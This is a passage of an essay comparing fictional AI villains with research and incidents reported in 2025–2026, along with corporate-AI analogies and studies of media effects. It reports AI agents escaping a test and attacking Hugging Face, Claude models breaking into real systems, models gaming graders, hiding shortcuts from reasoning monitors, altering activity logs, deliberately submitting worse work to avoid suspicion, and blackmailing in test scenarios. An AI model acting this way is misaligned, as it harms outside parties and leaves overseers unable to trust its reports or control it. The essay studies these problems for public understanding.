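Osawa and colleagues cannot say how many of the 115 AI characters belonged to companies. They recorded information about each AI's makers but decided that it didn't suit a numerical scale. Their method also hides how often writers reuse an idea, because the experts were supposed to keep only the original when several characters were alike.

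Among 1,413 high-grossing or prize-winning films, Cave and colleagues found 142 with AI, of which 86 showed or mentioned the people or organisations that made it. A corporation made the AI in 32 films, or 37% of those with an identifiable maker and 23% of all the AI films. A military organisation made it in 10, and in at least 44 of the 86 the AI came from neither.

Of the films in the sample, at most those 32 show a company making an AI and its interests causing a disaster. The researchers did not count how many do. In 10 of the 32, no individual scientist was in charge of the AI, so the company was the only maker shown.

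People may not remember that a company owns the machine. In interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, experts mentioned *The Terminator* most often, followed by HAL, and their other examples included *Ex Machina* and *Alien*. They thought popular stories typically featured evil AI and "invisible programmers". If audiences forget the programmers, they probably also forget the company that pays them, which would weaken any effect of these stories on trust in business.

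### Men in charge, machines with women's voices

Cave and colleagues were mainly interested in gender. Of the 116 AI makers in the films they studied, including companies classified by who led them, nine (8%) were female, compared with 22% of real AI professionals worldwide. The only AI company not led by a man is in *The Emoji Movie*, and its leader is a female emoji. The researchers argue that audiences associate corporations and armies with men, so setting AI in those places makes its creators seem naturally male, and that this may discourage women from entering the field. They counted portrayals and did not test whether the portrayals affect women's career choices.

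Diego and Aperture's founder, Cave Johnson, fit the pattern. Marie-France Tessier is an exception, a woman who shaped the purpose of two AIs, but her husband kills her for it. Her death is similar to what the report also found for three of the nine female makers, who either sacrifice themselves or are sacrificed in the plot.

SHODAN and GLaDOS have women's voices. The writers had left SHODAN's gender open, and it got a voice only with the CD version because the original floppy disks had no room for recorded speech. Marc LeBlanc, a programmer on the game, recalls that the team also considered making SHODAN male and having it put on a female voice in order to be "creepy or sexist".

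In *Portal 2*, Johnson's orders about his assistant Caroline made GLaDOS's gender part of the plot. In both the *Portal* games and *System Shock*, a male manager makes the fatal decision and a machine with a woman's voice becomes the villain that players remember. Wintermute has no settled gender and usually speaks to Case in the form of men he knows.

### Is the company the real misaligned machine?

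In December 2017, two science fiction writers argued that people worried about runaway AI should look at companies first. Ted Chiang began an essay for BuzzFeed News with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the world with strawberry fields. Chiang argued that technology companies already behave this way, since they pursue growth and market share regardless of the damage.

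In Chiang's view, the strawberry machine lacks insight, the ability to examine your own thinking and ask whether a goal still makes sense. Companies lack it too, even though the people in them have it, because the market does not reward companies for having second thoughts. He concluded that when Silicon Valley's leaders imagine a superintelligent AI, they are picturing their own kind of capitalism.

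Charles Stross made a related argument in a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Germany. He called corporations "slow AI". They have goals of their own, chiefly profit. The law treats them as persons, they can outlive everyone who works for them, and they replace employees much as a body replaces cells. Stross therefore thought we could learn something from their history about what to expect from artificial minds. Case's idea of the immortal multinational is an early version of the same comparison.

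Comparing a company to an AI shows how an organisation can do harm that none of its members would choose. If a firm pays each department to meet a narrow target, the departments may meet their targets and ruin the firm, much as an AI told to close customers' complaints may close them without answering them.

But much corporate harm isn't misalignment in the sense used here. A factory that poisons a river to save money may be doing what its owners want, in which case the owners are the problem. A company is misaligned when it does something its owners would also reject, for example when managers inflate the accounts to collect bonuses and bankrupt the business. Calling both kinds of company a runaway AI hides whether the owners have lost control or need to be restrained themselves.

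Companies are also restrained in ways that a machine might not be. The people in them think at human speed and can refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist, and courts can freeze a company's assets. A capable AI could run as thousands of copies, none of which has a family or a conscience to appeal to. Experience with corporations may therefore make AI look more manageable than it will be, as Stross partly concedes with the word "slow".

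Chiang's diagnosis of Silicon Valley also doesn't account for academics such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had set out the case for worrying about AI before he wrote and were not running technology companies. Even if every executive who fears AI were projecting, the machines could still be dangerous. The company and the machine can also both be dangerous, since a firm in a hurry may build a system it can't control.

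### Two disputes in November 2026

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses OpenAI of something close to that. On 16 November 2026 he sued the company, which makes ChatGPT, over an incident in July in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. "OpenAI put growth and speed ahead of safety," he wrote, as quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). His office's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), refers to the company's "unsafe experiments", a phrase that would also describe the tests run by Aperture Science, the company that owns GLaDOS.

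The suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights a community shares. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California says in its complaint that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta wants the court to make the company change its practices, give up the profits from them, and pay penalties of $2,500 per violation. He also says the July attack was "entirely foreseeable", as Huo reported in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

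OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company takes misalignment seriously and that since the incident it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). There is some support for the claim that other laboratories have the same problem. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic has reported that its own Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during controlled evaluations (City AM, *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*). But this does not answer the charge that OpenAI misled the public about its own problem.

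Two days after the suit, a coalition organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026). It says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors and staff. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist Oliver Hart and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible. The Center's own newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reported more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November.

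The timing was deliberate. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising more than $81 billion. The organisers also complained that in February the company had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development, as Constantin reported in *'Not a safe AI company'* (2026). Heidy Khlaaf, a researcher at the AI Now Institute, took the change as a sign that the company was "open for business", in comments the institute reproduced in *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*.

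Anthropic had answered similar criticism before the statement appeared. In October its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended what he calls a "race to the top", in which a company that builds responsibly at the frontier raises standards for others. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026) summarises the exchange. A spokesperson also told City AM that the company would welcome a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to coordinate the pace of its releases. This suggests that Anthropic sees a pause as worthwhile only if its rivals join in, which may be reasonable, though any competitor in a race could say the same.

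In both disputes, the critics describe a motive familiar from fiction, a company putting its own advantage ahead of safety. They accuse firms of moving too fast with safeguards that were too weak, while competing with others doing the same. None describes anyone like Diego, who has SHODAN's ethical constraints removed in order to steal a virus.

The companies also work under far more scrutiny than TriOptimum or Aperture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, reports that Anthropic warned investors of "political backlash" over its position on safety in a 335-page share prospectus, with about 100 pages on risks. OpenAI published an account of the July break-in on 26 August. Bonta opened an investigation in September, served a subpoena at the end of that month and sued less than seven weeks later. In the world of *System Shock*, governments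 turn on TriOptimum only after the Citadel disaster. *Neuromancer* has a regulator with police powers, the Turing Registry, but it concentrates on the machines rather than the dynasty that owns them.

Real scrutiny still depends heavily on what companies choose to reveal. If California's figures are right, OpenAI publicly disclosed at most a third of the times it lost control of its agents.

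## Which features of these characters match real AI systems, and which mislead?

Readers can check parts of these stories against the many reports of misbehaving AI systems that companies and outside evaluators published in 2025 and 2026. Most of the evidence comes from tests, some designed to provoke bad behaviour, so it is a better guide to what models can do than to how often they do it in ordinary use.

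### Removing SHODAN's ethics

SHODAN, the AI that manages a space station, starts to see itself as a god because a hacker disables the part of its software that governs ethics. A language model has no equivalent part. Its decent behaviour depends on the same internal numbers as its knowledge of grammar and chemistry, and engineers can't identify which ones contain its ethics.

Further training can still damage that behaviour, sometimes by accident. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes and not telling the user about them. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, about a fifth of its answers were harmful or hostile, such as suggesting that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The researchers called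 this emergent misalignment, because training on one narrow task had made the model harmful in many other areas.

They also trained a model on examples where the code was just as faulty but the user had asked for it for a computer security class. That model did not turn hostile, so the faulty code alone cannot explain the effect. A plausible explanation is that secretly giving people dangerous code is what a malicious assistant would do, and that training on it made the model more like that kind of assistant in general.

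Another of their comparisons is closer to *System Shock*. Some models were trained to go along with harmful requests, which is about the closest real equivalent to deleting a constraint. Those models did what bad users asked but were seldom hostile unprompted. The models trained on insecure code were sometimes hostile unprompted, yet they still refused many harmful requests. Edward Diego presumably expected an AI that would do whatever he told it, but SHODAN developed hostile aims of its own. The experiments suggest that obeying harmful requests and showing unprompted hostility are separate problems, and that removing a constraint mostly causes the first.

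Emergent misalignment is also less uniform than SHODAN's transformation. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe it as broad but uneven, with some questions drawing far worse answers than others. They tried several training schedules to teach the narrow task without the wider harm, and found no strong examples of success. They could also use the model's internal activity before the harmful training to partly predict which questions would get bad answers. This bears on whether SHODAN had a bad goal all along, because in real models at least some of the behavior that follows harmful training seems to depend on what the model was like beforehand.

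Real AI systems do have safeguards that people can switch off, but these sit outside the model, like the filters that companies often add. Testers routinely leave them off to measure what a model can do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four tests run this way, in which its Claude models got into real organisations' systems. The filters might have stopped the models, but leaving them off did not give Claude new goals.

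*System Shock* is right that one person with access can weaken an AI's safeguards, but it is misleading about what happens next. The remake's ending is also misleading, because restoring SHODAN's constraints makes it docile at once. Developers who retrain a damaged model have to test whether the repair worked, and the model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

### The fixation on tests

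GLaDOS keeps testing people whether or not anybody still needs the results, and Wheatley gets a rush of pleasure whenever someone completes a test. Research on real systems supports this part of the stories better than any other, although a real model takes the tests instead of setting them and may learn to aim for the score.

Reward seeking is hard to detect because a model that aims to do good work behaves the same as one that aims to get good grades, as long as the grader rewards good work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two apart. The team, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run, in which software grades a model's attempts and adjusts the model towards whatever scored well.

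The researchers made copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

An earlier version broke the promise 40% of the time when its documents described the grader as rewarding completion, and 24% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. For a version from late in the training run, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap in promise-breaking between the two beliefs had grown from 16 percentage points to 78.

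After learning that OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, the late version broke its promise about as often as it had before it saw any documents. Learning that the grader wanted honesty stopped most of the lying. A similar trend appeared in trivial matters of coding style, such as which quotation marks to use. Over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users and developers. Its behaviour changed comparatively little when the documents set users against developers and left out the grader.

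These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the results don't describe the product that OpenAI released. But Højmark and colleagues doubt that safety training would reliably remove the tendency. Training can only penalise behaviour that the grader catches, and a model that predicts the grader well will rarely do anything the grader would catch.

The researchers also distinguish models that want a good grade for its own sake from models that want it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. *Portal 2* has an example of each. Wheatley wants the rush from testing. GLaDOS gets past its examiners by assuring the scientists, after they install the morality core, that it has lost all interest in killing. The researchers' method cannot distinguish the two, since both kinds of model would follow the grader while they were being observed.

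The researchers count a model as reward seeking if changing its beliefs about the grader changes what it does. This test doesn't require the model to feel anything. Wheatley's itch illustrates the behaviour well, but the experiments contain no evidence of a craving.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In a much larger case in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating. Their findings are in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities.

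OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone on its own task. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on these started looking for ways to cheat, and some found a way to exchange messages. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them later took part in the attack.

METR concluded that the hundreds of agents that attacked a real company did so mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The agents already had a way to produce answers that would look correct, but they believed the scorer would also check the record of how they had got them and disqualify cheats. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never put that check in place.

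The evidence has some gaps. OpenAI could redact the report, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where marked. There was so much text that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also had to infer the motives of the agents under study from what those agents wrote while working. But those agents wrote about the scorer constantly and organised large projects around it, so the general conclusion seems safe.

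The agents' fixation on scoring led them to attack a company that had no part in their test. None of them was trying to rule anything, so the incident looks more like *Portal* than *System Shock*, although GLaDOS and Wheatley do their damage inside Aperture's own building.

### The villain who announces itself

SHODAN tells the hacker how little it thinks of him. GLaDOS hides its plans at first, but lies so clumsily that the player can tell it is dangerous. Game villains have to reveal their plans, because players can't enjoy defeating a plan they never learn about.

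Real models do reveal a surprising amount about themselves, though not by addressing their victims as these characters do. Many write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers can read it. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asked a late version of o3 for an odd number. Data attached to the request indicated that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model wrote that it would disregard the user. The researchers chose that example for its clarity. Across all their tests, the o3 versions mentioned graders in their written reasoning in 30–32% of cases but took the action the grader would reward in 39–42%. So in at least some cases, the model acted to satisfy the grader without mentioning it in its reasoning.

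Google has found that training can accidentally make such admissions less common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, meaning tricks that earn a good grade without properly doing the task, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

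The model had not become more honest. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silently, and the total grew in line with those signs, it took about 126 at the end. About 46 of those would have been silent, roughly four times as many as before.

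In a comparable run, the training process no longer had access to the model's reasoning, and the model mentioned shortcuts about as often as before. This supports Google's explanation. In the penalised run, training penalised mentions of shortcuts but still rewarded the shortcuts themselves, so the mentions became rarer. That run was small and did not produce a model that the public uses, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other systems.

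Google uses this as an example of why it avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. Even without a penalty, written reasoning may not reliably show how a model is thinking. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, is unusually good at controlling what appears in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when it came out because the test did not yet exist.

Models have also tried to hide what they had done. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation in which a Claude model obtained the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In the Hugging Face incident, agents looked for ways to alter the records of their actions. METR found successful alterations in about 7% of the records it examined, all on a small scale.

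The villainous speeches are probably the most dangerous feature of these characters to learn from. Someone who expects a hostile AI to sound like SHODAN may take a polite, uneventful conversation as a sign of safety. The Google run produced fewer warning signs but more cheating.

### Hatred and harm as a by-product

SHODAN despises people, and GLaDOS tried to kill the technicians before they had done anything to it. Wintermute shows no hatred; it kills the Turing agents because they have arrested the man it needs.

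Most of the serious incidents so far resemble Wintermute's killings in that the harm was a means to another goal. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for clues about the scorer and had nothing against the company. METR found agents that recognised the attack as outside their assigned task and joined it anyway. Models have also used blackmail in invented test scenarios, possibly influenced by the fiction in their training data, but there too the threat was usually a means to something else.

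The four incidents Anthropic investigated involved even less ill will. In each, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Somebody had configured the test wrongly, and Claude broke into real systems belonging to other organisations. All four tests came from the same outside partner. After finding the fourth case, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

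Whether this counts as misalignment is debatable. If the systems had been simulated, as the testers said, breaking into them would have been the models' job. But a careful human tester who noticed signs that the systems were real would stop and ask, and a model that carries on despite them has a fault of its own. The answer therefore depends largely on what each Claude model noticed, a question that doesn't arise in stories where the machine is hateful.

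The main exception is emergent misalignment, in which models trained on insecure code produce statements about enslaving humanity that SHODAN could have made. But the models were answering questions, and a model can produce hostile sentences without pursuing a hostile plan. The stories still mislead people who look for malice, because a system without malice can do a lot of damage while pursuing an ordinary goal.

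### Sudden awakening and gradual training

SHODAN re-examines its priorities once its constraints are gone. Skynet becomes self-aware in a moment, and Wintermute turns into something new as soon as 3Jane says the password. GLaDOS is the extreme case because it turns murderous almost as soon as it is switched on.

A language model changes in small steps during training, and bad tendencies can build up along with good ones. For example, an early version of o3 already took some account of what the grader would reward, and a late version did so far more. The results don't suggest that the model suddenly became conscious, and that wasn't necessary for the tendency to grow.

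People outside a company may still experience gradual training as a series of jumps, because they see only the finished models. The abilities themselves might also jump. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation the possibility that relevant abilities and tendencies change suddenly as models get larger.

The stories also leave out the possibility that gradual change may go too far without anyone noticing. Anthropic has a threshold meant to give early warning that AI is speeding up AI research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), evaluators with extensive access to private data agreed that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. They published the review in November, about four months after 15 July.

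*Neuromancer* comes closer to this situation than the games do, since its Turing Registry exists to stop AIs from making themselves smarter. In the novel, this is a crime that someone commits in secret. Real companies openly use AI in AI research and report differing results. In October 2026, Google found no significant overall speed-up in its research, although some parts of the work were becoming automatic, with people still involved. A transformation in a single night, as in the novel, would give regulators a more definite event to act on than this gradual change does.

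### One mind and many copies

SHODAN and GLaDOS are each one mind in one place, with a name and a voice. SHODAN wants to copy itself to Earth, but the hacker always faces a single opponent. A company can run thousands of separate copies of a real model at once, each with its own task and no direct information about the others.

The Hugging Face incident shows how differently such a group can behave. Some agents wrote with apparent excitement about finding the others. One became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found nine that had at some point worked on tasks that led back to this coordinator. The agents also developed signals for claiming a job, vetoing a plan or calling a halt. Some risked their own scores to run experiments whose results would help the rest.

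Wintermute's hired crew is a better comparison than either game, because Wintermute divides the work among agents who know only part of the plan. But Case and Molly have their own reasons for cooperating and might quit. The agents in July came from several models, but many of them faced the same problem and reached similar conclusions. Even their mistake about the scorer spread through the group, and hundreds acted on it.

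This makes the single villain misleading in practice. In *Portal*, Chell has only GLaDOS to defeat, whereas stopping one of the 700 agents would have left the other 699 at work. However, the group had a weakness that SHODAN lacks, because its agents communicated in writing and the investigators could later read most of it.

### The core that a hero can destroy

Both games end with the player reaching the machine's physical centre and wrecking it. A language model has no such centre. It is a very large file of numbers, and a company may run copies of it on many computers in several buildings, so destroying one computer would barely interrupt the service.

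Stopping a model that its owner controls is normally much easier than the games suggest, because the owner can stop running it. The owner has to notice a problem first, though. The activity around Hugging Face fell away after a large share of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, but the agents had been at work for several days by then. METR does not know why so many runs ended at that point.

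A model's maker can't switch off a copy that has been stolen or published. Anthropic lists security for the weights, the file of numbers that makes up a model, among its measures for preventing harm. The hacker's destruction of SHODAN's antennas, which stops it from copying itself to Earth, is therefore more realistic than the final battle.

The games also encourage the idea that strong defences are what protect people from a very capable machine. As of mid-2026, the main protection seemed to be that models' abilities were still limited, which is less reassuring. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because of those limits. They gave less credit to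 Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

Jurkovic and colleagues' review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. The reviewers were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. If they are right, the protection will weaken as models improve, even if nobody sabotages a safeguard and the models' goals stay the same.

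### Can a story count as evidence?

Some of these features match real systems quite well, but that doesn't show that the writers foresaw them. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) argued against drawing any conclusions about AI from films and novels. Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn that advanced AI could be catastrophic, was complaining that people kept responding to his warnings by citing *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*.

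He mainly argues that storytellers and forecasters have different jobs. He quotes Nick Bostrom's observation that films hardly ever show humanity suddenly going extinct without a fight. Such an extinction may be much more probable than human heroes beating an army of robots, but it would be dull to watch. A forecaster can also spread probability over many outcomes or admit to not knowing, while a novelist has to choose one outcome and fill in the details.

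Details are a large part of why these characters mislead, because each one makes the story more vivid but less likely as a forecast. SHODAN, for example, has its safeguards removed by someone, hates people, acts as a single mind, announces its plans, and has a core that a hero can reach. If each of these five features had an even chance of being true of a future AI, independently of the others, the chance of all five would be one in 32, or about 3%.

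Yudkowsky makes the related argument that an idea needs evidence before it deserves serious consideration. Each bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities. He treats the plot of *The Matrix* as a claim of 100 bits, or one possibility among 2 to the power of 100, which is roughly a 1 followed by 30 zeros. With 98 bits of evidence, only four possibilities would remain, and choosing among them would be easy. Almost all the evidence is therefore needed to narrow the possibilities to those four. Somebody who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* treats it as one of the four without having that evidence.

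He thought that the damage happens even though nobody believes the films. People treat the events in them as if they had happened somewhere else and ask whether they will happen again. He caught himself doing it, too. When someone cited a character from a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence about brain implants, he objected that the character had lost most of his equipment, then realised that he was treating fictional details as facts. He relied partly on priming experiments, some of which later researchers have failed to replicate, but his argument about evidence doesn't depend on them.

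People usually reply that stories can supply hypotheses even if they can't support them. A chemist can get an idea from a dream without making the experiment any worse. Wheatley's behavior in *Portal 2* suggests that a system rewarded for completed tests might come to pursue them and neglect everything else. Anyone could have set out to check this when the game came out in 2011. Højmark and colleagues did check something similar in 2026, but they built on earlier research rather than on the game, which they did not mention.

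The reply works for any single idea, but it doesn't address the bias in the whole collection. Writers choose dangers that make good scenes, so fiction has many rebellious machines and few models that quietly cheat on their training tasks. A researcher who took a list of dangers from fiction would probably have put such cheating near the bottom. Yudkowsky worried most about this kind of loss, in which images borrowed from fiction keep people from using their own imaginations.

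The matches between these characters and real systems are also weaker evidence of foresight than they seem. Wintermute, SHODAN and GLaDOS have dozens of features between them, so some were bound to come true, and anyone looking back from 2026 can pick those out. The resemblance would show foresight only if it were closer than a similar number of guesses would produce, and nobody appears to have measured that.

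### Do takeover stories distract from present harms?

Other critics object more to the attention these stories take up than to their accuracy. The 25 scholars interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* agreed that popular accounts of AI are unhelpfully extreme. Jennifer Chubb and her colleagues sorted the extremes into four kinds. In the hopeful stories, AI either solves all the world's problems or has something like magical powers. In the frightening ones, it either surpasses humanity and takes over or threatens people's jobs and safety.

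The scholars thought that these accounts mislead the public about what AI can do now and leave out most of what it is used for. They wanted more stories about care for the elderly, climate models, household chores and the unfair treatment of particular groups. They thought such stories are scarce because they are less sensational and attract less advertising money. One social scientist pointed out that the same technology can pick out movement in a drone's video and help to read hospital scans, so it is hard to label a single system good or evil.

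The interviews took place in the summer of 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT made language models familiar to the public. The scholars gave informed opinions about popular stories, but the researchers did not measure whether watching *The Terminator* made anyone less concerned about, say, biased hiring software. The interviews therefore cannot establish that the distraction occurs.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim more directly in survey experiments published in 2025, with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain. People who read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of concern to divide. However, a film or a twenty-hour game might affect people differently than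 headlines do.

Present harms have also become harder to separate from takeover stories. In 2020, an AI breaking out of a test and attacking a company would have seemed like spectacular fiction. In July 2026 this happened to Hugging Face, and California is suing over it. Anyone who had dismissed all such stories as a distraction would have been badly prepared for it.

The complaint is stronger when it concerns limited resources, such as research money, newspaper space and legislators' time. A committee that spends its hearing on Skynet has less time for software that wrongly denies people benefits, even if every member cares equally about both. Survey experiments that measure individual worry cannot show how often this happens.

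## How can a story change what people believe about a technology?

Researchers have proposed several ways a story might change its audience's beliefs. A film could work in more than one of these ways at once, but they lead to different predictions about who changes their mind, how fast and for how long. The experiments and surveys here mostly concern health, prejudice and technologies other than AI, and none tested Wintermute, SHODAN or GLaDOS. They give a rough idea of how large an effect such characters could have, but cannot show that these three had any.

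### Slow change through many stories

Cultivation is the theory that long exposure to media slowly moves people's beliefs toward the world that the media show. George Gerbner, a communication scholar, developed it for television in the 1970s. In his view, total exposure matters much more than any single programme. The theory predicts that heavy viewers will hold beliefs closer to the television world than light viewers do. It also predicts what Gerbner called mainstreaming, in which heavy viewers from groups that usually disagree, such as liberals and conservatives, hold more similar beliefs than light viewers from the same groups.

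Heavy viewers' beliefs about science should depend on what they see, and its portrayal on screen is mixed. Peter Weingart and colleagues reported in 2003 that science was dangerous in 60% of more than 200 films and went out of control in 35%. However, Anthony Dudo and colleagues (2011) classed 80% of scientists on American television as good and 3% as bad. Somebody who watches plenty of both might come to see science as both promising and risky.

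In December 2016 and January 2017, the polling firm YouGov asked 1,600 American adults how much attention they paid to science fiction films and television shows, and how likely they considered various consequences of editing human genes. People who paid more attention to science fiction rated both the benefits, such as fixing diseases, and the risks, such as discrimination, as more likely. Both patterns remained after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, education, knowledge of genetics, politics, religion and attention to news.

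The survey also measured more general unease, such as whether people thought gene editing "messes with nature". Attention to science fiction had no overall relation to this unease. But liberals who followed the genre closely were more uneasy than other liberals, and conservatives who followed it closely were less uneasy than other conservatives, as mainstreaming predicts. The researchers looked for the same convergence between more and less religious people, and between people who defer to scientists and people who don't, but found neither. The survey's support for the theory is modest because only one of the three comparisons showed convergence.

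### Absorption in a single story

Narrative transportation, or absorption in a story, could change beliefs in an evening, whereas cultivation takes years. Absorbed readers are less inclined to argue with what the story implies. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, suggested two further reasons why these readers might change their minds. The story may feel like something they have lived through, and they may grow attached to its characters and adopt their views.

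Green and Brock measured absorption with a questionnaire of 15 statements, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it", which readers rated on a seven-point scale. In three of their four experiments, people read a bestseller's true account of a psychiatric patient stabbing a little girl to death in a shopping mall. Readers who were more absorbed agreed more with the beliefs the story implied and noticed fewer false notes in it.

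These results alone can't show that absorption changed anyone's beliefs, because readers who already feared psychiatric patients may have found the story more gripping. The fourth experiment, with 258 people and a different story, addressed this by giving readers different instructions on how to read. Instructions that reduced absorption also reduced agreement with what the story implied.

Green and Brock found that labelling a story as fact or fiction made little difference to its effect on readers' beliefs. *The Problem of Evidence (2)*, a post on a University of Cambridge website, questions whether this was a proper test, since everybody read the same text. The objection seems especially strong for science fiction, because a realistic story about a murder, even when labelled as fiction, is not much like a story about an insane computer running a space station.

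Later work has made absorption look less complete and less important. *Narrative Transportation* (Green and Appel, 2024), a review of the research, describes absorption as rising and falling during a story and peaking in suspenseful scenes. Absorbed people still think about themselves and the real world. If their own experience contradicts the story, they may become critical and stop being absorbed. An AI villain might therefore persuade people who have never used an AI system more easily than people who use one every day.

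*Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) combined 14 studies, nearly all about health, that compared a story with a non-narrative message such as a brochure. Stories were more persuasive immediately afterwards, by 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). They also absorbed people more, but absorption accounted for only about 0.01 of the 0.14, and for no reliable part of the advantage later on. This estimate is rough because only seven of the studies measured absorption or something like it, but it suggests that most of a story's advantage comes from something else.

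### Framing and priming

Framing means presenting an issue so that one interpretation stands out. *The Terminator* presents dangerous AI as a war between people and machines, whereas *System Shock* presents it as the result of a corrupt executive's orders. If framing matters, the two should lead people to favour different remedies even when they cause equal alarm. Viewers of the film might want to keep AI away from weapons, while players of the game might want stricter rules for companies. A researcher who asks people only how worried they are would miss this difference.

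A frame can also spread in a simpler form than the story it came from. For *Popular culture and genetics; friend, foe or something more complex?* (2019), Roberts, Archer and colleagues interviewed a woman they call Tina, who explained her fear of human cloning by mentioning *The Boys from Brazil*, a 1978 film in which a Nazi hunter discovers 94 clones of Hitler. The film leaves open whether the clones will turn out evil, because the conspirators also have to reproduce Hitler's upbringing. That doubt tends to disappear when people use the title as shorthand for the dangers of cloning.

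Priming is bringing an idea to mind just before a question, to see whether it changes the answer. If a pollster mentions Skynet and then asks about AI, people may give more worried answers because they are thinking of the film, even though their beliefs haven't changed. An effect caused by priming should appear at once, soon fade, and occur only in people who know the story. To tell it apart from a lasting change, researchers can ask the same people again some weeks later without mentioning the story.

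### Fiction remembered as experience

Some people have spent twenty hours trying to outwit SHODAN in a game, though nobody has dealt with a real machine like it. The political scientists J. Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave use the term "synthetic experience" for what people take away from fiction like this. People remember invented events somewhat as they remember real ones, and draw on them when a similar situation comes up. Yudkowsky did this when he argued about a fictional character's lost equipment as if it were a fact about brain implants.

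If the idea is right, people should use details from stories to answer factual questions, especially about subjects they have no experience of, and there is some evidence that they do. In 1991, Richard Gerrig and Deborah Prentice found that readers seemed to adopt false statements from a story, such as that mental illness is contagious, as beliefs about the real world. David Rapp and colleagues later found that readers also used information from fantastic settings to answer real-world questions, but less than they used information from ordinary settings. Science fiction may therefore be a weaker source of synthetic experience than a hospital drama.

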